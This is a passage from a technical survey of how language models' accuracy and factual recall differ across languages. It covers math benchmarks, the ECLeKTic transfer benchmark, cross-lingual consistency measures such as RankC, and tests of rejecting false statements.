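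The weighting may make these gaps look smaller than they are. The easiest level counts for one-fifteenth of the score, so a 2.15-point gap could come from a 32-point drop on the easiest problems or a 4-point drop on the hardest. For many of the models, the gap must have come mostly from the easiest level, because they solved almost none of the harder problems.

The test's settings contributed a lot to that failure. Hämmerl and colleagues limited each reply to 2,000 tokens and counted an answer only if the model put it in a specified box. In a trial run with the settings they adopted, Qwen3-235B solved 92.8% of the easiest English problems, 3.2% at the second level and none above that, for a score of 6.6. *PolyMath* reports 54.6 for the reasoning version of this model, with about 40% correct at the hardest level. Gemini 2.5 Flash boxed an answer in only about a quarter of its replies, even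 in the high-resource languages. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that their scores are lower than *PolyMath*'s because they gave each model a single attempt, but the token limit seems a much more likely reason.

The limit could also disadvantage some languages. The hardest problems average 118 tokens in English and 604 in Odia with the tokenizer of one Qwen model, so a model that reasons in Odia would reach the limit sooner.

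### How both results can be true

Although the two studies' headline results seem to differ, the strongest models in both did almost equally well across languages, and the smaller ones were less consistent. In *PluraMath*, for example, GPT-5.4 gave a boxed answer every time and averaged 16.2 in the four high-resource languages and 15.7 in the 18 new ones.

The choice of languages accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. MGSM includes no language with as little text as Chuvash or Lower Sorbian, and *PluraMath* found only small gaps in languages with more text, such as Polish and Greek. *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?* similarly found that models did worst in Luxembourgish. It also found that they did better in English than in German and French, but this gap could be real or could come from translation and grading errors, as some gaps in MGSM did.

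It is unclear whether harder problems widen the gap between languages, because most models solved too few of them under *PluraMath*'s token limit. Harder problems might widen it, since one misread condition can ruin a long argument. Odia, Amharic and Chuvash were already the most difficult of the new languages at the easiest level, so a gap can appear on problems well below olympiad level.

Models do not always do better in English on hard math problems. *AI4Math* (2025) tested six models on university-level problems written in Spanish and translated into English. Most showed no significant difference between the two languages, and GPT-4o did better in Spanish without instructions to reason step by step. These models are old, but the result is consistent with the small gaps that other studies found in high-resource languages.

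### Reasoning in the language of the question

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and many do so in English whatever the language of the question. A student who reads only Thai can't follow those steps or find a mistake in them. Developers can make a model reason in the user's language, but this has usually reduced accuracy to some extent. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that a small amount of extra training made models follow the user's language more often, but did not eliminate the loss of accuracy.

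Later work has found the same pattern, with varying losses. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a test for Southeast Asian languages, models did as well or better when they reasoned in English. The advantage was largest in low-resource languages, and the strongest models depended on English less. *MET* (2026), which used moral rather than mathematical questions, measured an average loss of 2.17 points when a prompt forced Qwen3-4B, a small model, to reason in the user's language.

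One possible reason is that models get far more practice at reasoning in English. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) tested this by giving models equal amounts of training in reasoning in English and in the user's language. The researchers trained separate versions of an 8-billion-parameter model for French, German, Spanish, Swahili and Chinese, with about 500,000 worked examples per language. Some versions learned to reason in the language of the question and others in English. With equal training, the average disadvantage of reasoning in the user's language was only 1.9% to 3.5%, much less than earlier studies had suggested, and it was concentrated in complex problems. A model calculates in successive stages called layers, and the researchers then copied a block of middle layers from a version that reasoned in English into one that reasoned in the user's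 language. This reduced the disadvantage further without changing the language the model reasoned in.

The rest seemed to depend largely on whether the model understood the question. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) also identifies this as a major bottleneck. If a model misreads a problem in Swahili, reasoning correctly in English afterwards will not solve it. This may be why *PluraMath* found only limited gains from instructing models to reason in English, although the token limit makes that result hard to interpret.

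*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Models rewarded for reasoning in the language of their training problems did so in 94.9% of attempts, so controlling the language was fairly easy. English still had an accuracy advantage, which was smaller on average in a broader evaluation but remained large for some combinations of model and language.

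English isn't the best language to reason in for every problem. *x1* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B could solve some MGSM problems by reasoning in another language after failing in English. Some of these successes may come from the extra attempts, since a second try in English would also solve a few. *x1* trains models to pick a language for each problem, which makes more sense than a fixed rule if the differences between languages are real.

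An early result suggested that improvements in English reasoning might not carry over to other languages. In *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) made a model reason for longer. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose by 20 points in English but by an average of only 1.94 points in other languages. However, the model had just 1.5 billion parameters, and the later training experiments suggest that the imbalance can be fixed.

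With a smaller model, reasoning in English is usually the safer choice when only the final number matters. A teacher who wants students to follow each step in their own language may reasonably accept losing two or three points of accuracy.

### The quality of other multilingual tests

MGSM received unusual scrutiny because so many developers used it. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research India audit of the wider field, covers 51 benchmarks, or collections of tests, with 242 datasets in 219 languages.

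The audit reports that 36% of the languages appear in only one benchmark, but elsewhere it counts 48 such languages, which would be 22%, so the exact share is uncertain. Either way, dozens of languages have no second test that could expose a mistake in the first. The audit also found that 56% of all pairings of a dataset with a language used material translated from English, which could contain mistakes like those in MGSM. The ten best-supplied languages typically have tests for 14 kinds of task, while most of the 160 low-resource languages have tests for one to three.

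Questions written in the local language avoid translation errors but can still contain other errors. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a manual check of MILU, a benchmark made from Indian exam questions. The researchers found mistakes in the source questions and released a corrected version.

A model may also have seen the test during training. To test for this, Uppadhyay and colleagues reworded each question nine times and checked whether models did better on the original wording. They found signs of prior exposure in 45.5% of model-language pairs on MGSM, compared with 1.7% on Global MMLU, which is newer. They also asked models to pick out the original question from near-copies, a task on which guessing would score 20%. Models recognized 44.0% of the English MGSM questions and 29.6% of those in other languages. If a model has partly memorized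 the English questions, its English score will be too high, and the gap will look like weaker reasoning in the other languages.

Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that the quiz is fragile. It mentions the name of the test, and when they changed only that name on 100 identical questions, one model's recognition rate moved by 23 points. The near-copies also varied in quality across languages. English questions probably did leak more, but the difference between 44.0% and 29.6% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much.

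### When to blame the model

Peter and colleagues showed how much of a performance gap between languages can come from the test. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of such a gap came from the model. They tested agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as email and calendars, on machine-translated tasks in ten languages. With three attempts per task, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages.

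The researchers then had a model compare failed attempts in other languages with successful English attempts at the same task and decide what had gone wrong. Human reviewers agreed with the model in 128 of 140 sampled cases. After adjusting for how often each kind of failure occurred, the researchers attributed 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation and 10% to grading.

Repeated attempts help separate translation errors from agent errors, because if an agent solves a translated task even once, the translation can't have made it impossible. Translation was at fault in 59% of cases where the agent failed every time, while the agent itself was at fault in 75% of cases where it failed only sometimes. The extra failures outside English mostly involved taking the wrong number of actions or writing a poor reply. Errors in quantities hardly increased in any of the three agents examined for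 this, which fits the small gaps between languages in the strongest models' mathematics results.

Before an accuracy gap between languages can be attributed to the model, people need to check every translation, including those of questions that models answered correctly. Grading has to accept numbers the way speakers of each language write them, and models need a high enough output limit to finish their reasoning in every language. The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce. On 250 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of nearly three points, so most of the remaining differences among the strongest models on the corrected MGSM are too small to be meaningful. The English questions should also be new to the model, or at least reworded.

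A gap that passes all these checks can still come from failures of language, logic or arithmetic. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) uses a model judge to sort wrong answers into these three types. A model that misreads Swahili needs better training in Swahili, while one that adds up wrongly needs better training in arithmetic, whatever the language.

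## Facts recorded in only one language: the ECLeKTic benchmark

A language model may be able to recall a fact only when asked in a particular language. For example, it may be able to name Tobias Meister, Brad Pitt's German voice, only when asked in German. Division is different, because a model that has learned to divide in English needs no further information to divide in Swahili. Goldman and colleagues built the ECLeKTic benchmark to measure how often models can recall a fact in one language but not in another.

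### Building the test

Goldman and colleagues started from July 2023 versions of Wikipedia in 12 languages. Seven use the Latin alphabet (English, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish) and five use other scripts (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Hebrew). In each language they sampled 100 articles that had no counterpart in the other 11, had at least 200 characters and were viewed at least 100 times during 2023. They then used Google's Gemini to write a question and an answer from the first ten sentences of each article.

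Native speakers discarded questions that gave away the answer, referred back to the article or asked about general knowledge such as science. They also added any context that foreign readers would lack. Software translated the remaining questions into the other 11 languages, and a second group of people corrected the translations, using English as an intermediate language for pairs such as Korean and Hebrew. Of the 1,200 articles, 384 yielded a usable question, and each question appears in 12 languages, for a total of 4,608 test items. The questions are spread unevenly across the source languages, with 64 from Hindi and only 16 from German.

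Some translation errors remain in ECLeKTic, as in MGSM. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese version of one question calls the "Rock Basement" festival "Rock Cellar". The Japanese version of another asks when the Sarwadharma inscription, an artifact from Java, was "published" instead of "issued".

### Overall success and transfer

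The questions are closed-book, and a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, grades each reply with the relevant Wikipedia passage in front of it. Goldman and colleagues then pair each question with each target language and calculate two scores:

overall success = pairs answered correctly in both the source and the target language / all pairs

transfer score = pairs answered correctly in both languages / pairs answered correctly in the source language

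A model that knows few of the answers can still have a high transfer score if it gives those answers in every language. Overall success and the transfer score have the same numerator, so dividing the first by the second gives the share of questions that the model answers correctly in the source language.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall success was 11 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Pro's, mostly because of its higher transfer score. Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall success of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%, so it answered about 64% of the questions correctly in their source language. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 52.6% and 77.0%, so its source-language accuracy was about 68%. Overall success would have risen to about 44% if only source-language accuracy had improved, and to about 49% if only transfer had improved.

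However, a higher transfer score does not always mean better transfer. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) point out that models often answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly in any language. It treats all languages equally, yet its transfer score is only 50%, because it will get half of the questions it answered correctly in the source language wrong in the target language. A model that becomes more consistent in its source-language answers will get a higher transfer score even if its performance in other languages has not changed relative to the source language.

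To correct for this, Bajpai and colleagues asked each question ten times in every language. If *s* is a question's success rate in the source language and *t* its average success rate in the target languages, the two measures are:

transfer score = sum of (*s* × *t*) / sum of *s*

adjusted score = sum of (*s* × *t*) / sum of *s*²

The adjusted score is the slope of the line that best predicts *t* from *s*, and a score of 100 means the model does equally well in both. The two scores are identical for a model that always gets a question right or always gets it wrong. The table shows results for several of the 20 models tested.

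| Model | Correct in source language | Correct in other languages | Transfer score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1 | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
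| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |

The transfer score rose by 12 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, but the adjusted score rose by only about 3, which is within the margin of error. The Pro models' 12-point rise may therefore also come partly from more consistent answers in the source language. Measuring how much would require repeated attempts by both Pro models.

Bajpai and colleagues conclude that progress on ECLeKTic has stalled, while two reasoning tests are nearly solved. But in their data, the median adjusted score was 65 for models whose training data ended before January 2025 and 75 for models whose training data ended later. The difference disappeared only when they let an algorithm move some of the newer models into the older group. Developers have since released stronger models than any in the table.

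### Script, direction and size

For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer scores ranged from 23.5% for questions about Portuguese-only facts asked in Japanese to 100% for questions about German-only facts asked in Indonesian. These extremes rest on very few questions, since there are only 16 German ones and 23.5% would be 4 correct answers out of 17. A more reliable pattern is that facts transferred best between languages that share a script. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages but uses the Latin alphabet, and transfer between it and them was about as good as transfer among the European languages.

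Bajpai and colleagues found the same pattern across their 20 models. The adjusted score averaged 79 between languages with the same script and 62 between languages with different scripts. Script made almost no difference on mathematics or on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They suggest that the gap arises because models have trouble matching names across scripts. Piratla and colleagues have direct evidence for this. Two earlier Gemini models recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy they had lost when questions were translated if the names were left in their source-language spelling.

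Transfer scores were also higher from Hindi than into it. Facts from Hindi pages had an average transfer score of 78.6% in other languages, while facts from other languages' pages scored only 59.6% when the question was in Hindi. The two scores cover different facts, though, and Indian topics may have more coverage in English than Wikipedia's article lists suggest. One question in the benchmark is about when the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi was established, and the institute's own website is in English.

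Goldman and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Overall success rose with almost every increase in size. The transfer score, which measures the share of a model's knowledge that carries over to other languages, rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but the fivefold increase from there to the largest model added only about 7 points.

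### Giving the model hints

Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help.

| Added to the question | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5 | 62.3 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3 | 64.4 |
| The name of the source language | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| The source language and the article's title | 47.4 | 75.8 |
| The source passage, in its original language | 94.3 | 96.0 |

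General advice made no significant difference, but naming the language raised overall success by 7 points. The model had evidently learned some of these facts but did not retrieve them without that hint. When the prompt included the passage, the model had little trouble answering in a different language, so Goldman and colleagues attribute the main difficulty to retrieving the fact.

The rise from 34.5% to 94.3% is larger than better transfer alone could achieve. Without hints, the model answered about 55% of the questions correctly in their source language, so even perfect transfer would have raised overall success to only about 55%. The rest of the rise came from giving the model facts that it could not produce in any language.

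Bajpai and colleagues argue that this kind of recall matters less in practice because models can now search the web. The last row of the table supports this argument, provided the pages found agree and the search finds one in the source language. A search in Japanese for a district in Spain, for example, may find nothing.

### Does a missing article mean missing text?

The benchmark relies on the assumption that if the Korean Wikipedia has no article on Tobias Meister, a model's training data probably contains little or nothing about him in Korean. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia is only a proxy, since they can't inspect every model's training data.

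The ECLeKTic paper also reports results for a second version with 964 questions about widely viewed articles, each tested only in languages whose Wikipedia lacked the article. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8%, close to its 65.0% on the original version, which shows that the results do not depend on obscure topics. The second version does little to test the assumption that a missing article is a sign of missing text in that language, because it relies on the same assumption.

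Piratla and colleagues checked the web directly for six languages with different scripts. They compared the number of languages in which web pages mention a question's subject with the number in which models answer correctly, and found little correlation. Models can answer correctly in a language even when the subject is missing from its web pages. For example, models correctly stated in almost every language which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, an Indian pilgrimage site, although the researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

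The most direct test is to remove facts from the training data. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a small model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They prepared 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, and trained other versions of the model on the Persian text with certain sentences deleted. For each fact, the model had to rate the correct answer above four plausible wrong ones. The table gives each version's accuracy in Persian on the facts it got right in English.

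| Persian training text | Also correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 39.9 |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 48.9 |
| Complete | 59.7 |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 61.6 |

Deleting unrelated sentences did not lower the score, so the losses came from the missing facts and not from the smaller amount of text. Of the 59.7% score, about 20 points depended on Persian sentences about the subjects, and a model with no Persian training could score 27.5% through guessing and other cues. That leaves about 12 points for transfer from English.

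Deleting the sentences that contained both Einstein and Princeton removed only about half of the Persian contribution. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model pieced facts together from neighboring sentences. This is a problem for ECLeKTic because a language can lack an article on a subject and still have many pages that mention it. The benchmark's transfer scores probably include some facts that the models learned directly in the target language.

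The size of this effect in large models is unknown. Oji and colleagues used a model with 572 million parameters and one pair of languages with different scripts. They also found that transfer depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned the subject. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions transferred barely better than guessing, while the best-performing group, with 1 to 10 million mentions, reached 51%. Training on the complete Persian text brought that group to 82%.

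*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) proposes an even cleaner design, in which researchers insert invented facts into the training text and so know exactly how often each one appears in each language. The score divides the benefit of training on a fact in another language by the benefit of training on it in the language of the question. If training on a fact in French helps a model answer in German half as much as training on it in German would, the score is 50%. A model that learns better in general gains from both, so its score does not rise merely because it has learned more.

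### Country facts in 13 languages

Another approach avoids the assumption about Wikipedia by asking about facts that belong to a particular country. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models know which country a city, artist, athlete, landmark, festival or politician comes from. The test contains about 805 different questions, each in 13 languages, though the paper describes it as 10,000 country-related facts. Several models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but failed in English, Hindi and Swahili.

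The researchers tested 14 open-weight models and compared their error rates on questions in the relevant country's language with those on questions in the other languages.

| Model | Errors in the country's language | Errors in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.6% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.7% | 66.0% |

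All 14 models made significantly more errors in the other languages. Some of this surely reflects real differences in knowledge, but the test has a serious weakness. The correct answer is always one of 13 countries, and in the left-hand column it is always the country associated with the language of the question. A model that knew nothing and always answered "Saudi Arabia" in Arabic, "Japan" in Japanese and so on would make no errors in that column and get every question in the other column wrong. The less a model knows, the more such guessing could widen its gap between the columns. ECLeKTic is less exposed to this problem because its answers are names, dates and other details that the language of the question does not reveal.

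When asked in English, Llama 3 70B correctly placed Dijon in France. In Hindi, it misread the name as part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil. The model had stored Dijon's location but did not recognize the name in Hindi script. Turkish and Swahili, which use the Latin alphabet, had lower error rates than their limited training text would suggest, which is consistent with ECLeKTic's results for Indonesian.

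### Missing knowledge or scattered answers

The usual explanation for these failures is that a barrier between languages keeps the model from retrieving a fact it learned from Hindi text when it is asked in Hebrew, so it guesses. Piratla and colleagues argue that the model usually does retrieve the same knowledge in Hebrew, but with less confidence, and that its answers vary more.

Piratla and colleagues give the example of Kreeda Bharti, an organization with a Wikipedia article only in Hindi. It was founded in 1992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the correct year in Hindi. If a barrier blocked this knowledge in Hebrew, the model's answers could center on any year, which the researchers call biased error. If the knowledge were available but uncertain, the answers would spread out around 1992, which they call unbiased error.

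In their mathematical model, each possible answer has a score, and its probability grows exponentially with that score. An unbiased error shrinks all the scores in the target language by the same factor, which flattens the probabilities but keeps the answers in the same order. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 80% in Hindi and four wrong answers have 5% each. Halving the scores in Hebrew replaces each probability with its square root, rescaled so that the total is 100%. The correct answer then has a probability of 50% and each wrong one 12.5%, so the language model fails half the time even though the correct answer is still the most likely. If the correct answer had a probability of 99% in Hindi, it would have 83% in Hebrew.

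The two accounts make opposite predictions about repeated attempts. If answers scatter around the correct one, asking ten times and taking the most common answer should increase agreement between languages, but if the model favors a different answer in Hebrew, voting will only make that answer more likely to be selected. Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from each of several models and found that agreement between languages rose as they combined more answers. Agreement was also higher on questions that a model answered confidently in the source language, as the mathematics implies.

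They estimate that about 90% of ECLeKTic questions fit the scatter account. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes questions that the model had no difficulty with in any language. GPT-5 answered 64.6% of questions correctly in the source language and 58.6% in the others, and the remaining 10% of questions could account for that entire six-point gap.

Other results better support random variation as an explanation. GPT-5 answered 50.9% of pairs correctly in both languages and about 8% correctly only in the target language, where the fact supposedly has little or no coverage. Random variation would produce such cases, whereas a barrier between languages would not. On questions that ask for a year, which a program can grade without a model judge, combining ten answers left no statistically significant gap in three of four models. However, there are only about 70 such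 questions, so a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

Piratla and colleagues also tried combining translations instead of answers. They gave the model the question with up to five translations, none in the script of the source language, and asked for a single reply. With five translations, overall success (Goldman and colleagues' term; Piratla and colleagues call it a transfer score) rose by 12 points for DeepSeek-R1, from 23.7% to 35.7%, and by 3.5 to 5.1 points for the two Gemini and two GPT-5 models. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well, at 36.2%, when it translated the question into English first.

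The method used the benchmark's corrected translations, which an ordinary user would not have. It also often failed between Hebrew and Indonesian, which Piratla and colleagues count as low-resource. On those questions, GPT-5 fell from 46.6% to 31.0%, and GPT-5 mini from 26.8% to 14.6%. These scores come from only about 60 questions, but the drops are large enough to take seriously, and they affect speakers of low-resource languages, who most need the help.

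Setting the model's randomness to zero is no substitute for voting. At zero, Gemini answered 1986 every time on the Kreeda Bharti question, while its answers at the normal setting averaged 1991.7. That average is close to the correct year, but it does not show that 1992 was the most common answer. The model may have learned only the approximate period.

The scatter account is convincing for many facts in languages that models handle well, and Piratla and colleagues limit their claim to these languages. It does not explain why answers scatter more in translation, which other researchers have studied by looking inside the models. Barriers also remain a plausible explanation when a model fails to recognize a name, such as Dijon in Hindi.

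### Letting the model choose the language

A model that knows a fact but does not reliably recall it may do better with a different route to the answer. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* tested this on ECLeKTic by having models work out the answer in another language and then translate it back. Accuracy improved in all six models tested, but the results depended on the route.

| How the model answered | Correct answers |
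|---|---|
| Directly | 38.4 |
| By reasoning in the language of the question | 44.6 |
| Through English | 47.6 |
| Through the source language, which the researchers named | 51.0 |
| Through a language it chose after considering where the fact came from | 53.1 |
| Combining 13 attempts in the language of the question | 50.6 |
| Combining 13 attempts in languages it chose | 59.3 |

Going through English helped, but it works poorly for facts that English pages hardly mention. One Italian question asks where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his law degree. When the model went through English, it named the University of Buenos Aires, the obvious guess for an Argentine lawyer. When it could choose the language, it identified the name as Hispanic, switched to Spanish and correctly named the National University of La Plata. A Japanese question concerned a district called Preconsa.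 When the model put the question into English, it changed the name to "Prikon" and found no answer. When it used Spanish, it recovered the correct spelling and named the builder. The researchers chose these examples from cases where English had failed and free choice had succeeded, so the examples show how the method can work but not how often it does.

Models scored two points higher when they chose the language themselves than when the researchers told them the correct one, a difference only about twice its standard error. The extra step of thinking about the subject's origin may explain it, since reasoning helped even when models did it in the language of the question.

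A single attempt in a chosen language did better than 13 combined attempts in the language of the question, so more computation alone does not explain the improvement. Switching languages within one reply did not help. In 99% of cases the model kept the answer it had reached in the first language, so separate attempts are more useful.

The researchers also tested facts that Wikipedia covers in every language used for the questions. Accuracy rose from 54.6% with direct answers to 66.2% through English and 70.4% through a chosen language. A barrier between languages cannot be the whole explanation, because the relevant text exists in the language of the question and the model was most likely trained on it.

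When the model answered each ECLeKTic question 13 times with free choice of language, at least one answer was correct for 81.7% of the questions, but the combined answer was correct for only 59.3%. Some of the difference comes from lucky guesses. In the other cases, the model had the knowledge to answer correctly but failed to select the correct answer over its wrong ones.

Users of current models may see smaller gains, because the researchers turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in reasoning to study its visible steps. Bajpai and colleagues found that turning it on raised the model's accuracy outside the source language from 29.4% to 44.5% without special instructions. About 95% of that reasoning was in English.

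### Consistency beyond accuracy

Working through other languages also made the model's answers more consistent. When the model answered directly, its answers in two languages agreed in 49.8% of cases. When it worked through a fixed set of languages and combined the results, agreement rose to 74.1%. Some increase was inevitable, because two correct answers to the same question agree.

To separate the two effects, the researchers sorted pairs of answers into three groups: both correct, one correct and both wrong. They noted how often direct answers agreed within each group, and then calculated the agreement they would expect if the new method changed only the sizes of the groups:

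expected agreement = sum over the groups of (old agreement rate in the group × new share of pairs in the group)

The result was 68.1%, so about 18 points of the 24-point increase in agreement came from better accuracy and the other 6 from something else. When the model made a single attempt in a language of its choice, agreement reached 70.8%, compared with an expected 66.4%.

The researchers count the additional agreement as a benefit, since applications built on a model need predictable behavior. It is less clearly a benefit for someone who wants correct answers. Two correct answers nearly always agree, and a correct answer rarely agrees with a wrong one, so most of the extra 6 points must come from pairs in which both answers are wrong. The method makes the model more likely to repeat the same mistake in both languages, so a person who checks an answer by asking again in another language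 would be less likely to notice the mistake.

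## One factual question, several languages, different answers

The ECLeKTic questions concern facts recorded mostly in one language, but models also give conflicting answers about facts that are easy to find in almost any language. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA2, an older Meta model, in Chinese what the capital of Canada is. It answered Toronto, although its internal calculations had already produced Ottawa.

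### RankC

Comparing only a model's first choices measures consistency coarsely. If the correct answer ranks first in English, the result is the same whether it ranks a close second in Greek or last. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduced a finer measure called RankC, which later studies have adopted.

Each question comes with a list of candidate answers, translated into every language. The model's probabilities put the candidates in order, and RankC compares the orders in two languages from the top down:

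P@j = number of candidates in the top j in both languages / j

w_j = e^(N − j) / (e^(N − 1) + e^(N − 2) + … + e^0)

score for one question = w_1 × P@1 + w_2 × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N

N is the number of candidates, and the weights (w) make agreement near the top count most. RankC is the average score over all questions.

Suppose a model ranks three candidates as A, B, C in one language and as B, A, C in another. With three candidates, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first choices differ, so P@1 is 0. The top two are A and B in both languages, so P@2 is 1, and P@3 is always 1 because it covers the whole list. The score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

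If the second ranking were A, C, B, the score would be 0.88. Qi and colleagues illustrate this case with a question about the original language of *The Godfather*. The model ranks Italian first whether it is asked in English or Spanish, and the two rankings differ only in the lower places. The correct answer is English, but the score is still 0.88 because RankC measures only how closely the rankings agree.

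Chance alone produces some agreement. Two random rankings would have an average RankC of about 16% with ten candidates and about 38% with four. A RankC of 40% is therefore well above chance with ten candidates but barely above it with four.

### Larger and newer models

Qi and colleagues tested several sizes of BLOOM, an open-weight model family, on BMLAMA, a set of 6,792 factual questions in 17 languages with about ten candidate answers each. From the smallest version (0.56 billion parameters) to the largest (7.1 billion), accuracy rose from 21.1% to 27.8%, and consistency across languages, measured by RankC, rose from 23.1% to 26.3%. They concluded that larger models become more accurate without becoming more consistent, but the figures support a weaker claim, that consistency rose about half as much as accuracy. Size also mattered less than other differences between models, since XLM-RoBERTa,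 an older model with only 0.35 billion parameters, had a RankC of 32.0%.

Newer models show a closer link between consistency and accuracy. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) both use BMLAMA to measure agreement between English and other languages. RankC was 35.2% for Gemma 3 4B and 42.2% for Gemma 3 12B, and 39.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 41.9% for Qwen 2.5 14B. Accuracy rose by similar amounts. The comparison is rough because the figures for the smaller models come from one study and those for the larger models from the other. All four scores are well below 63%, the level that the 2023 study counts as high.

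Newer models are not more consistent on every test. On academic multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, Liu and colleagues measured a consistency score (RankC) of 68.6% for Qwen 2.5 14B and 76.1% for the newer Qwen 3 14B. On BMLAMA, which tests simple facts, Qwen 3 14B scored 38.9%, slightly lower than Qwen 2.5 14B.

A stricter measure counts only the facts that a model gets right in every language. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) applied it to multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 54.2% accuracy in nine high-resource languages and 42.3% in three low-resource ones, but answered only 5.3% of the questions correctly in all 12.

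### Sampling the same question repeatedly

RankC requires a fixed list of candidate answers, which ordinary users do not provide. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, let four models answer freely in English, German, Spanish, Swedish, Bulgarian and Korean. The models were Gemma 3 12B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered every question ten times at each of two randomness settings, with varied wording. Manev then converted the answers into English and compared how often each answer appeared in each pair of languages.

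The comparison uses a standard statistic, the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P and Q are the shares of each answer in the two languages and M is their average, then:

distance = √((KL(P, M) + KL(Q, M)) / 2)

KL(P, M) = sum over all answers of P × log₂(P / M)

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two languages have no answers in common. Averaged over questions, it ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. The distance on a single question would be 0.28 if a model always gave the same answer in Bulgarian, but in Korean gave that answer 85% of the time and a different one 15% of the time. An average of 0.28 could also come from complete disagreement on 28% of the questions and identical answer shares on the rest.

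Questions about capitals had an average distance of 0.13, compared with 0.40 for a person's city of origin and 0.41 for occupation. Much of the distance may reflect different choices among correct answers, because a person can have several occupations and Manev deliberately included facts with more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone with dual citizenship. Some of it is also noise, since two sets of ten answers in the same language would rarely match exactly. The result for capitals is the best evidence of real inconsistency, because most countries have only one capital, but the distance is among the smallest.

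### Rejecting false statements

A model that picks the right answer from a list may still accept a false statement shown on its own. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, tested this with 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database. They made four false versions of each fact by replacing either the subject or the object, once at random and once with something more closely related. For example, "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" might become "Ottawa is the capital of jazz" (random) or "Ottawa is the capital of Peru" (related). Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the true and false statements in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese, for a total of 20,000. Five models then judged each one true or false.

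Llama 3.1 8B recognized true statements about equally well in German and Korean, but rejected far fewer false ones in Korean.

| Correct judgments by Llama 3.1 8B | German | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| False statements with a related subject | 55.6% | 29.4% |
| False statements with a related object | 58.0% | 29.8% |

On MMMLU, a translated academic test, the same model's scores in the two languages are only about five points apart. Mistral Nemo was also 21 to 23 points worse at rejecting false statements in Japanese than in European languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two Qwen 3 models had no such gap.

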